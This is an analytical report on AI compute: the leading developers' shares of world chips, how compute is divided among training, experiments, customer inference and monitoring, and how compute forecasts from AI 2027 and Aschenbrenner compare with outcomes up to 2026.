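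Anthropic has rented compute from a competitor, SpaceXAI. A developer that falls behind in sales may earn more by renting out its chips than by using them, so compute moves to the leaders without anyone building a new data centre.

But Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic is committed to paying its suppliers for years. If sales slowed, it would have trouble meeting those commitments, let alone adding to them.

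Google is the biggest obstacle to further concentration in those two companies. It owned about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and DeepMind was using a little under half of Google's running chips. If Google raised DeepMind's portion to 70% and kept its own share of the world's stock, DeepMind would have about 17% of the world's compute. Google would have to take that capacity from its other businesses or from its cloud customers. Anthropic is one of the largest of those customers and has promised Google $121.3 billion. Anthropic warns in its filing that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs".

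Even if Google prevented OpenAI or Anthropic from dominating, the leading developer could still have a high share, because the leader would then be DeepMind. Meta is less likely to take first place because it has fewer chips and needs many of them for its advertising systems, although it has signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Open-weight models spread compute more widely because anyone can download them and run them on their own or rented chips, which no leading developer controls. Epoch AI notes that models such as DeepSeek's are not far behind the leaders in quality and that demand for them may be surging. Video generation, robotics, biology and recommendation systems also use compute that no leading developer controls, and together they may explain much of the compute outside the five largest developers.

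China's compute is mostly out of reach for American developers. Dean projects that China will have about 13% of the world's total in 2027 and expects nearly all of it to go to a unified national effort, which would make China a serious rival to the American companies. Dean takes the idea of a unified effort from the AI 2027 scenario. If Chinese companies continue to compete with one another, none of them is likely to approach the leader's share, but their chips still limit how much of the world's compute the leader can have.

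A share of 14% to 20% looks reasonable for whichever developer is largest at the end of 2027. This is slightly above the 12% to 18% that OpenAI's own targets imply, because another company may have overtaken it by then. For the end of 2028, about 17% seems a fair central estimate, with a range of 12% to 25%. The largest share would be roughly at the low end if OpenAI's growth slowed to match its 2030 target and no rival did much better. To reach the high end, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep growing their compute a third faster than the world total for three years and reach a combined share of about 45%, with one holding somewhat more than the other.

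## Dividing a developer's compute between training, research and inference

A developer can use a million H100e to train one very large model, test thousands of research ideas or answer customers' questions. Forecasts of AI progress depend on this split, because only part of a developer's compute goes into making better models. Developers rarely publish the split, and most of the evidence comes from reports about their finances, which break down spending rather than chips.

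### Six uses, with blurred edges

Dean divides the leading company's compute into six uses. The last column covers the final quarter of 2027, when the company in the AI 2027 scenario is racing its rivals.

| Use | What the chips do | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Produce the company's models | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | Run models that write training material | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
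| Research experiments | Test new methods | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Research automation | Run AI agents that help researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Customer inference | Run finished models for customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | Run cheaper models that check the others' output | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average compute (H100e) | | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million |

The same computation can fit two of these rows. When a model writes text for another model to learn from, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is training. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference for the purpose of training. Dean gives synthetic data its own row and counts reinforcement learning as training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference on AI governance depend on whether developers use it to serve customers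 or to train models inside the lab.

Training runs are just as hard to distinguish from experiments. If a company trains a large model and decides not to release it, one analyst may count it as a training run and another as a costly experiment. Much of the disagreement about 2024 comes from this choice.

### How Dean derived the rows

For 2024, Dean pictures OpenAI using 100,000 H100s for four months of pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and then the same number for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. Averaged over the year, these two jobs use about 54,000 chips, or 22% of 250,000, while the table has 40%. Smaller models and abandoned runs could explain the difference, but Dean doesn't list any.

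The synthetic data row is a guess about how OpenAI made its reasoning models. In Dean's example, a large model generates 5 trillion tokens and the smaller GPT-4o generates 500 trillion, of which OpenAI keeps about one in sixteen, leaving about 35 trillion tokens to train on. The experiments row assumes an average of 10,000 H100s, which Dean considers enough for a range of small and large trials. Research automation in 2024 amounts to about 16 minutes of generated text per employee per day.

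Dean checks the customer inference row against the number of tokens OpenAI was serving. About 30% of the fleet is 75,000 H100s, which could process about 800 trillion GPT-4o tokens a year at 10% of their peak speed, or roughly 2 trillion a day.

The other estimate in the check starts with a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes this output tripled by the middle of the year, to 400 billion tokens a day, and then quadrupled to 1.6 trillion as OpenAI released its first reasoning models. He uses an average of 1 trillion tokens written per day for the year and assumes the models read as many as they wrote. The total is again 2 trillion tokens a day.

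This check confirms the order of magnitude but isn't precise enough to distinguish a 15% share from a 30% one. One trillion is the midpoint between the mid-year and year-end figures, so it leaves out the slow first half. If growth was steady between Dean's three figures, the average was only a little over half a trillion a day, or about 1.1 trillion including the text that the models read. Processing that much at 10% of peak speed would take about 16% of the fleet. But the 10% is also a guess, and at 5% the two estimates would match again.

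In the scenario, the company stops large pre-training runs in 2027 and keeps improving a model it trained in 2026. AI agents produce more research ideas than the company has chips to test, so experiments take a rising share of compute. Research automation stays at 6% because additional agents would have too few chips for their experiments. The share serving customers falls because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research. Even so, the compute serving customers grows from 75,000 H100e to about 2 million.

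Dean assumes that a monitoring model using a tenth as much compute checks half of all tokens, which adds a twentieth to inference compute. In late 2027, customer and research inference together take 19% of the fleet (13% + 6%), so monitoring would take about 1%, but the table has 4%. The 4% may be closer to the truth. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies a lot by workload. At that rate, monitoring all customer and research inference would take 3.8% of the fleet.

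Dean also expects the share of internal work devoted to alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) to fall from 5% to 3%. Alignment compute would still rise about 90-fold, from roughly 3,000 H100e to 280,000, because the fleet would grow sixtyfold and internal work would take a larger share of it.

### Where OpenAI's research compute went in 2024

Epoch AI in effect tested the training and experiment rows by comparing OpenAI's total research spending with the cost of the models it released. Press reports on documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading its research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and $5 billion of research and development (R&D) in all, including training.

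The second step was to price the final training runs, meaning the runs that directly produced the released models. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the number of training operations and converted it to chip-hours. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, since companies train a model some months before its release. All the final training runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending.

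Epoch AI summarises the result by saying that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, but it uses the word broadly. The remaining $4.5 billion also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The conclusion holds even with fairly large errors in the inputs. If OpenAI spread research costs over three years instead of two, final runs were 8% of R&D. If GPT-4.5 was at the top of all three ranges, it cost $1.2 billion, and final runs were still only about a quarter of R&D. A bigger worry is that the investor documents included projections for the last three months of the year.

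Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

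A company that trails the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy methods that others have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

OpenAI's spending on inference compute grew much faster in 2025 than its spending on R&D compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending that year at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion. Subtracting that from a total cloud bill of $16.3 billion leaves about $7 billion for inference, four times as much as in 2024. Epoch AI describes the 2025 split between R&D and inference as roughly even.

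For Anthropic, Epoch AI used figures that The Information reported near the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. Anthropic also expected $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%, which puts the cost of serving customers at 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The split is 60% R&D and 40% inference. The $2.7 billion may be slightly high, because the cost of serving customers usually includes some non-compute expenses.

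The table compares these splits with Dean's. Dean's R&D figure combines training runs, synthetic data, experiments and research automation.

| | Dean, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | Dean, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 33% | 26% | 30% | 45–50% | 40% |
| All R&D | 65% | 74% | 68% | 50–55% | 60% |

Dean's estimate of the customer share was about 7 percentage points too high for OpenAI in 2024. In 2025, it was 15 to 20 points too low for OpenAI and 10 points too low for Anthropic. Dean also expected the customer share to drift down, but OpenAI's nearly doubled.

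The experiments row has a larger error, though its size depends on definitions. Dean's 40% for training runs is close to OpenAI's accounting, in which "training" took 44% of compute spending, but final runs for released models took only 7%. Even if Dean was right that synthetic data took 20% and research automation 1%, about 46% of OpenAI's 2024 spending remains for trial runs, unreleased models and other research. Dean allowed 4% for experiments, less than a tenth of that. If all of the remaining spending counts as experiments, OpenAI had already passed the 35% that Dean expected in late 2027.

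### What Anthropic's filing shows for 2026

The accounts in Anthropic's October 2026 filing don't break down compute expense by use. EconoTimes reports a single compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion. A year earlier, the expense was twice the revenue.

The ratio of revenue to compute, which Forlini reports that Anthropic is trying to improve, still helps to limit the possibilities. It was 2.08 in the second quarter and, according to Sacra, 1.72 in the third. Sacra cautions that the ratio doesn't reveal the company's gross margin, because the expense includes compute that serves no customers. But an analyst who assumes how much compute it takes to earn a dollar can calculate the split:

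**inference share = compute cost of serving customers per dollar of revenue × (revenue ÷ compute expense)**

| Compute cost of serving customers, per dollar of revenue | Inference share, April–June 2026 | Inference share, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 83% | 69% |
| 30 cents | 62% | 52% |
| 20 cents | 42% | 34% |

In 2025 this cost was about 60 cents. At that cost, customers would have used 125% of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026, which is impossible. So serving customers must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, and the 2025 split can't be carried forward unchanged.

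According to the headline of Downing's article on the filing, most of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D. If that was true in the second quarter, serving customers took less than $2.8 billion of compute, or at most 24 cents per dollar of revenue. That would be a very quick fall from 60 cents, but rapid growth in demand for a scarce product makes it possible. An inference share of 35% to 50% seems most reasonable for mid-2026, and Dean's 28% for that year again looks too low.

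### Why spending, chips and yearly averages differ

All these splits are of spending, and they can differ from the split of chips because a company can pay very different prices for its compute. Anthropic's third-quarter expense is an extreme case. About half of it went to short-term compute, which may have supplied only 500,000 of its 2.3 million H100e. If Anthropic had used all the short-term chips for customers and the rest for research, inference would have taken about half of the money but 22% of the chips.

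The same number of chips can also do different amounts of computation. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs take 10% of R&D spending and reach 35% of the chips' peak speed, while the rest of R&D reaches 15%, final runs perform 21% of the operations. Measuring in operations would therefore narrow the gap between Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates somewhat, but would not close it.

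A company may understate its inference spending by recording the cost of serving free users as marketing instead of including it with the cost of serving paying customers. If OpenAI's $1.8 billion for inference in 2024 left out another $0.9 billion for free users, the true inference share would be 35% instead of 26%. OpenAI has around a billion users, so how it accounts for those who don't pay could change the inference share a lot.

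OpenAI's inference figure probably also leaves out the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. If those chips equaled a quarter of OpenAI's fleet in 2025, counting them would raise OpenAI's inference share from 50% to 60%.

Yearly averages also understate how much compute a large training run uses while it lasts. GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 chips while it was training, or 16% to 40% of OpenAI's average fleet that year. Averaged over twelve months, the same run used only 4% to 18%. To estimate the size of a training run, a forecaster should use the share of chips it occupies while it is training. Dean's 40% is at the top of that range for GPT-4.5, so it is high but defensible for a single run, though much too high as a yearly average for final runs.

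Allocations can change within a week. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving other models onto the chips.

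### The case for a balanced split

Developers have an economic reason to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, so we can expect the two to be of similar size. A developer can often reach the same quality either by training a model longer so that it needs less computation per answer, or by training it less and using more computation on each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute, the developer needs the least total compute when the two are similar.

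Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, for a total of 101. If it uses ten times as much for training, it needs only a tenth as much for inference, so each takes 10 units and the total falls to 20. If it increases training compute tenfold again, it uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference, and the total returns to 101. The product of the two numbers is 100 in every case, and for a fixed product, the sum is smallest when the numbers are equal.

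The exchange doesn't have to be one for one. Let β be the number of tenfold increases in training needed to save α tenfold amounts of inference. At the cheapest split, a small shift in either direction leaves the total unchanged, so the extra training costs exactly what it saves in inference:

**β × training = α × inference**

**training's share = α ÷ (α + β)**

If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same results by a factor of 100, then β = 1 and α = 2, and training should get two-thirds of the compute. A developer with 300 units should spend 200 on training and 100 on inference. If it spent 150 on each, it could get the same results with about 283 units by training somewhat more and using less inference.

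Experiments suggest that the exchange rate between training and inference compute is rarely extreme. Epoch AI finds that in most tasks, using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute tenfold, which puts training's share between a third and a half. Coding and formal mathematics can be quite different because a computer can check many attempts with little compute. In these fields, using 100,000 to 1 million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which puts training's share at 56% to 67%. These figures describe wide ranges of compute, not any company's exact position, so they are only a rough guide.

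The argument fails once a developer can no longer trade one kind of compute for the other. If customers want more answers and further training can't reduce the compute each one needs, only inference compute will keep growing. The argument also assumes that developers know future demand when they choose how much to train, which they don't. And a developer that expects cheaper chips next year has a reason to shift compute from training to inference, because it pays for training first.

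OpenAI's even split in 2025 is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because the formula covers only the training of the model that customers use, while OpenAI's R&D half also includes experiments and models it may never release. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, almost four times the $0.5 billion it spent on final training runs. If we count all R&D as training, however, training was nearly three times as large as inference. The argument makes a hundredfold gap unlikely, but a forecaster can't use it to decide whether customers will get 30% or 70% of the compute.

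Dean's split for late 2027 would be hard to justify by this argument. If everything except customer inference counts as training, training gets almost seven times as much compute as inference, well outside the range of measured exchange rates. But a company racing to automate research isn't trying to serve its present customers with as little compute as possible, so the formula would no longer apply.

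### Customers' pull on compute in 2027 and 2028

One reason to expect customers' share of compute to grow is that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found in April that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. The investment firm 22V Research (2026) expects a larger part of Anthropic's compute to earn revenue over time, though it writes for investors who would like that to be true.

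The share of compute a developer needs for inference depends heavily on the revenue each chip earns. In Dean's forecast, the leading company earns $45 billion in 2026 with about 1.1 million H100e serving customers, or $40,000 per H100e. In 2027 it earns $140 billion with an average of 1.8 million, or $78,000 per H100e. If each H100e still earned $40,000, the company would need 3.5 million to reach the same revenue. That would be a third of its average fleet for the year, twice the share Dean assigns to serving customers.

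Anthropic's current annual earnings per H100e are mostly below $78,000. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to $67 billion a year. If half of a fleet of 2.3 to 3.7 million H100e was serving customers, each of those H100e earned between $36,000 and $58,000 a year. Earnings could rise if better models command higher prices or more efficient software lets each chip serve more customers, but competition usually lowers the price of a token.

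Demand may also weaken. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) calls the third-quarter result disappointing by the company's standards because revenue grew "only" 45% in three months, though he expects growth to pick up again. A slowdown would free chips for research but make the next year's chips harder to pay for.

### The pull of automated research

Both companies say they want AI to do much more of their research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, automated research is the core of the company's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't automate its research. OpenAI reportedly plans to spend $121 billion on research computing in 2028, which also suggests that it doesn't expect serving customers to use nearly all of its compute.

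AI agents already do a lot of work inside OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Together, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025, partly because OpenAI's compute had grown.

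In October 2026, Epoch AI found that this coding-agent spending had recently been doubling about every month. Projecting that rate forward would be risky, because the trend is short and one new model may have caused much of it. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 per day for the median researcher in April and $150 in June, then a plateau into July and a jump to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

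These amounts are still small compared with OpenAI's total spending on compute. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 researchers whose daily spending follows a log-normal distribution that fits the two published figures. The average is then about $3,800 per researcher per day, because a few heavy users raise it far above the median. That comes to $1.4 billion a year, or 2.5% of OpenAI's compute spending, which was probably running at roughly $55 billion a year. The true share should be lower, because this estimate uses customer prices, which are higher than the cost of the chips.

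Counting agents gives a much smaller number. For 1,000 researchers, 3.1 agent-workdays each equals about 1,000 agents running around the clock. Dean forecasts 1.3 H100e per running agent in early 2027, and at that rate 1,000 agents would need well under 0.1% of OpenAI's fleet. This estimate may be too low, because Dean assumes special inference chips that OpenAI didn't have and the agents may have used more computation than Dean assumes. The true share is probably between the two estimates, and so below Dean's 4% for 2026. If monthly doubling continued while the fleet tripled each year, the share would reach 4% within a month on the high estimate and in about eight months on the low one.

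Dean's scenario needs far more agents than this. In the last quarter of 2027, 6% of the company's compute is about 1 million H100e, which runs 600,000 copies of its model. The number of copies depends on memory. Dean imagines an inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make it up). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes remain for the agents' working histories. Dean estimates that this is enough for 440 agents per chip.

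For every token, the chip must read all 16 terabytes of parameters and histories. At 720 terabytes per second, it can do this 45 times a second, so each agent produces 45 tokens a second. A company that wants faster agents can spread one copy of the model over ten chips and run only ten agents on it. Each then produces about 1,350 tokens a second, but 1,000 chips support only 1,000 agents instead of 440,000. Dean assumes a compromise between these two setups, and a smaller model by the end of 2027.

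The estimate of 440 agents per chip holds only if the company compresses the agents' histories. With the model dimensions that Dean gives, an uncompressed history of 20,000 tokens would take about 250 gigabytes even at 4 bits per number, and only 44 agents would fit. Current models often share stored values between parts of the network, which can save most of that space, but agents that work for days have long histories that could fill it again.

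Even agents that need little compute to run could shift a lot of compute to internal use through the experiments they propose. An agent that runs on one or two H100e can start a training experiment that needs thousands. This is the strongest part of Dean's reasoning, and it explains why the forecast gives experiments almost six times as much compute as the agents. OpenAI also expects compute to limit research more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

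Whether a company would give up customers to run these experiments depends on how much they speed up its research. If a month of experiments gives it a much better model than its rivals have, the lost revenue could be worth it. If the gain is modest, the company will struggle to justify to investors running experiments on chips that could earn $40,000 a year. OpenAI and Anthropic will both have very large compute bills in 2027, so serving customers is likely to still take 40% to 60% of their compute. For 2028, 30% to 65% seems a fair range. Customer inference could fall to Dean's 13% if a company keeps its best model for internal use and has investors willing to fund that choice.

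## How forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 compare with what happened

Dean's forecast is now 20 months old. We can score its first two years against sales data, which cover all of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and company accounts, which extend slightly later. We can also test the projections Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, ten months before Dean's.

### Comparing like with like

A forecast can look more or less accurate than it was if it is compared with the wrong figure. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold 20 million by then, so the forecast was 10% too low. Only about 16 million were running, and against that figure the forecast would be 12% too high. The sales figure is the right comparison because Dean calculated the stock from each year's production and allowed no time for installation.

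The date matters even more for a fast-growing company. Dean's forecast of 1 million H100e for the leading company in 2025 is an average over the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI began the year with 386,000 H100e and ended it with 1.74 million. Its average was about 0.9 million if its compute grew by a steady percentage, or 1.06 million if it grew by the same amount each month. Someone who compared the forecast with the year-end figure would conclude that OpenAI had exceeded it by 74%.

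Revenue figures also depend on whether they give the year-end rate or the total for the year. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, but the company booked only about $13.1 billion over the calendar year, according to *The $25B that isn't $25B*. The site is not a strong source, but its figure fits other evidence on OpenAI's growth.

Anyone grading the forecasts also has to decide which company to score. Dean, replying to critics in forum comments as romeo, explained that the revenue forecast is for roughly whichever AI company earns the most, not for OpenAI. That definition is reasonable, but if a grader picks the largest company separately for each measure, the combined figures may not match any real company. This made little difference in 2025, but it matters in 2026 because Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue while probably still having less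 compute.

### AI 2027's first two years

The table scores the forecast by these rules. The leader's compute and its cost are for OpenAI.

| | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Forecast for 2026 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at year-end, chips sold (H100e) | 18 million | 20 million | 40 million | about 51 million |
| Leader's average compute (H100e) | 1 million | 0.9–1.1 million | 4 million | 2.8–3.8 million |
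| Leader's compute cost | $12.5 or $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $30 or $40 billion | about $50 billion |
| Leader's revenue over the year | $14 billion | $13.1 billion | $45 billion | OpenAI about $35 billion, Anthropic $50 billion or more |

All four forecasts for 2025 were close. For 2026, the world stock is ahead of Dean's forecast. Manufacturers had sold about 31 million H100e by the middle of the year, while a steady rise between the forecast's two year-end figures would have reached 27 million. The projection of 51 million for December assumes that sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the period since 2024. Even without that assumption, Dean's figure of 40 million for December looks too low. Manufacturers sold about 11 million H100e in the first half of 2026, and the same amount in the second half would bring the total to 42 million.

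OpenAI's compute will probably fall a little short of the 4 million. This estimate assumes OpenAI ends 2026 with 4.3 to 5.9 million H100e, the range implied by its budget and expected power capacity.

The cost forecast is hard to score because Dean gives two sets of figures, and picking the closer one after the fact would make the forecast look more accurate than it was. The table that divides compute by purpose has $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026, while the table of the company's finances has $16 billion and $40 billion. For 2027 the first table is higher, with quarterly costs that add up to $120 billion, compared with $100 billion in the second. Dean doesn't explain the differences.

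Both figures are too low for 2026. OpenAI has budgeted $50 billion, at least 25% more than Dean expected, and is probably getting less compute than Dean expected. Dean underestimated the price of compute. In Dean's tables, the yearly cost of using one H100e falls by nearly 40% between 2025 and 2026, to $7,500 or $10,000, but OpenAI's spending and compute imply $13,000 to $18,000, little changed from 2025. At Dean's prices, $50 billion would have paid for an average of 5 to 6.7 million H100e.

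How well the revenue forecast did depends on which company it is compared with. Anthropic took in $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it will pass the forecast $45 billion for the year unless its sales fall by more than a quarter in the last three months. OpenAI's revenue for the year is probably nearer $35 billion, judging by the two companies' combined revenue in August. If Anthropic counted sales through cloud companies the way OpenAI does, its 2026 total would be roughly a quarter lower, at around $37–42 billion, slightly below the forecast.

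### Two errors that partly cancelled

Dean's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, but it started from a stock that was too high. This was because Dean assumed, in a footnote, that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023. The next table traces the errors through 2025, using 7 million H100e as the best baseline for the end of 2024.

| Million H100e | Dean | Sales data | Dean's error |
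|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | 7 | +1.5 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Rounding or retired chips | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | −2 |

The close match came partly from errors that offset each other. With the right starting stock and everything else unchanged, Dean would have projected 16.5 million, which is 18% too low instead of 10%. The gap is larger if the forecast's growth rate is used instead of its production figures. Dean projected that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it grew about 2.9-fold. Applying Dean's rate to the correct starting stock of 7 million gives less than 15 million.

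The starting error hardly affects the forecast of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, because an extra 1.5 million is only 1.5% of that total. Later production matters far more. To reach 100 million from the 20 million H100e actually sold by the end of 2025, the stock needs to grow 2.24-fold a year, almost exactly the 2.25-fold growth that Dean projected.

Total sales now seem likely to reach the forecast 100 million H100e before the end of 2027. If manufacturers have sold 51 million by the end of 2026, they need to sell another 49 million in 2027, about 1.6 times as many as in 2026. Even the slowest of the three growth paths considered earlier, in which capex grows only as fast as the companies' cash flow, would just about achieve this. With the 2.2-fold growth that the packaging plans imply, total sales would pass 100 million in October 2027 and reach about 119 million by the end of the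 year. The number of chips running would still be close to 100 million at the end of the year, so graders could easily disagree about whether the forecast was too low or exactly right, depending on whether they count chips sold or chips running.

This depends on the second half of 2026. If sales were flat and the year ended at 42 million, additions would have to grow 2.6-fold in 2027 to meet the forecast, which would probably be too high. But flat sales are unlikely, because Epoch AI found that TPU shipments, measured by compute, doubled in the third quarter.

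### Aschenbrenner's clusters and investment

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his forecasts in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he put at about 10,000 H100e in 2022, and assumed the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year. He guessed that total AI investment would grow more slowly, doubling each year.

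| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Outcome or current plans |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, about 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e (Colossus 1, September 2024) |
| Largest cluster, about 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW, tens of billions of dollars | 1.1 million H100e (Colossus 2, July 2026) |
| Largest cluster, about 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW | 3.7 million H100e (Hyperion, due January 2028) |
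| World AI investment, 2024 | $100–200 billion | $230–270 billion, by Dean's estimates |
| World AI investment, about 2026 | $500 billion | $770 billion to $1 trillion |
| AI chips shipped, 2024 | 5–10 million H100e | about 5.2 million H100e |
| AI chips shipped, about 2026 | tens of millions of H100e | about 31 million H100e |

Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast has been very accurate so far. OpenAI's Abilene campus has about 1 million H100e and 824 megawatts of IT power, which comes to about 0.94 gigawatts for the whole site. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it would have cost about $31 billion, in line with his forecast of "tens of billions".

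But he rounded his clusters to powers of ten, so his forecasts are easy to meet. Anything from 320,000 to 3.2 million H100e rounds to a million. Starting from 100,000 in 2024, growth of anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.6-fold a year would fall within that range. Epoch AI's finding that the record for a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year is better support for his growth rate.

The comparison also treats each data centre as one training cluster, but Epoch AI cautions that the two can differ. A company may divide one site among several jobs or link several sites for a single job. Aschenbrenner's sizes are for clusters of chips that train one model together, so his forecast could be right about the size of data centres but wrong about how many chips train a single model.

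His figure for 2028 cannot be checked yet. Epoch AI's trend would reach 10 million H100e around the middle of that year, but reaching that size within the year would take a site 2.7 times as large as the largest one Epoch AI lists for January. Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could set a record and concluded that the size of the largest site is unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028.

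Aschenbrenner underestimated investment in AI. The world probably spent about $465 billion on AI in 2025, close to what he expected for 2026. He expected investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, but it may approach that level in 2026. Dean's forecasts were also too low, at $400 billion for 2025 and $600 billion for 2026.

He was less accurate about what would limit growth. He thought electric power would probably be the biggest constraint on supply and chips a smaller one. In January 2026, however, cloud companies told TSMC that its silicon was the bottleneck. He did expect wafers to become a serious problem within the decade, since his table projected that by 2028 AI would need about as many leading-edge wafers as TSMC produced in all of 2024.

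A broader review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rated three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was not about hardware.

### What the AI 2027 authors have said since

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario, so a pace of 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted. It puts the overall pace at about 65%. Compute growth was "mostly on pace", and OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

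The overall score depends on how much weight compute gets. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, and counting all 15 equally raises the average pace to 75% and the median to 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they think compute matters less for tracking AI progress than its share of the predictions suggests. That seems sensible for judging the whole scenario, but it makes the 65% a poor measure of the chip forecast.

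Compute and ability can diverge, as scores on SWE-bench Verified show. The scenario predicted that the best score on this benchmark, a test of how well models fix real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.

The largest training run may be an exception to the good compute score. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo were very uncertain, but their best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5. Training GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming mid-range estimates of its chip count and training time and chips running at 30% of peak speed. Agent-1 was forecast to finish training in February 2026 and to take 20 times as many operations. OpenAI had roughly the compute that Dean forecast for the leader in 2025, so if the guess is right, the forecast was wrong about how the company would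 use its chips.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since moved its dates for AI progress back. It published a heavily revised timelines model in December 2025 and a post in January explaining how its forecasts had changed. AI 2027 has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allow for slower growth in training compute and researcher numbers, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own median dates for full coding automation were later still, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

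The forecasters attribute most of their uncertainty about timelines to what a given amount of compute can achieve. Better chip data would therefore do little to narrow down when the scenario's events might happen.

### Criticism and replies

The forecast of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 drew the most direct criticism. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called it implausible and noted that OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. OpenAI later projected $100 billion for 2028. The historical record also seemed to support the critics, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue that quickly.

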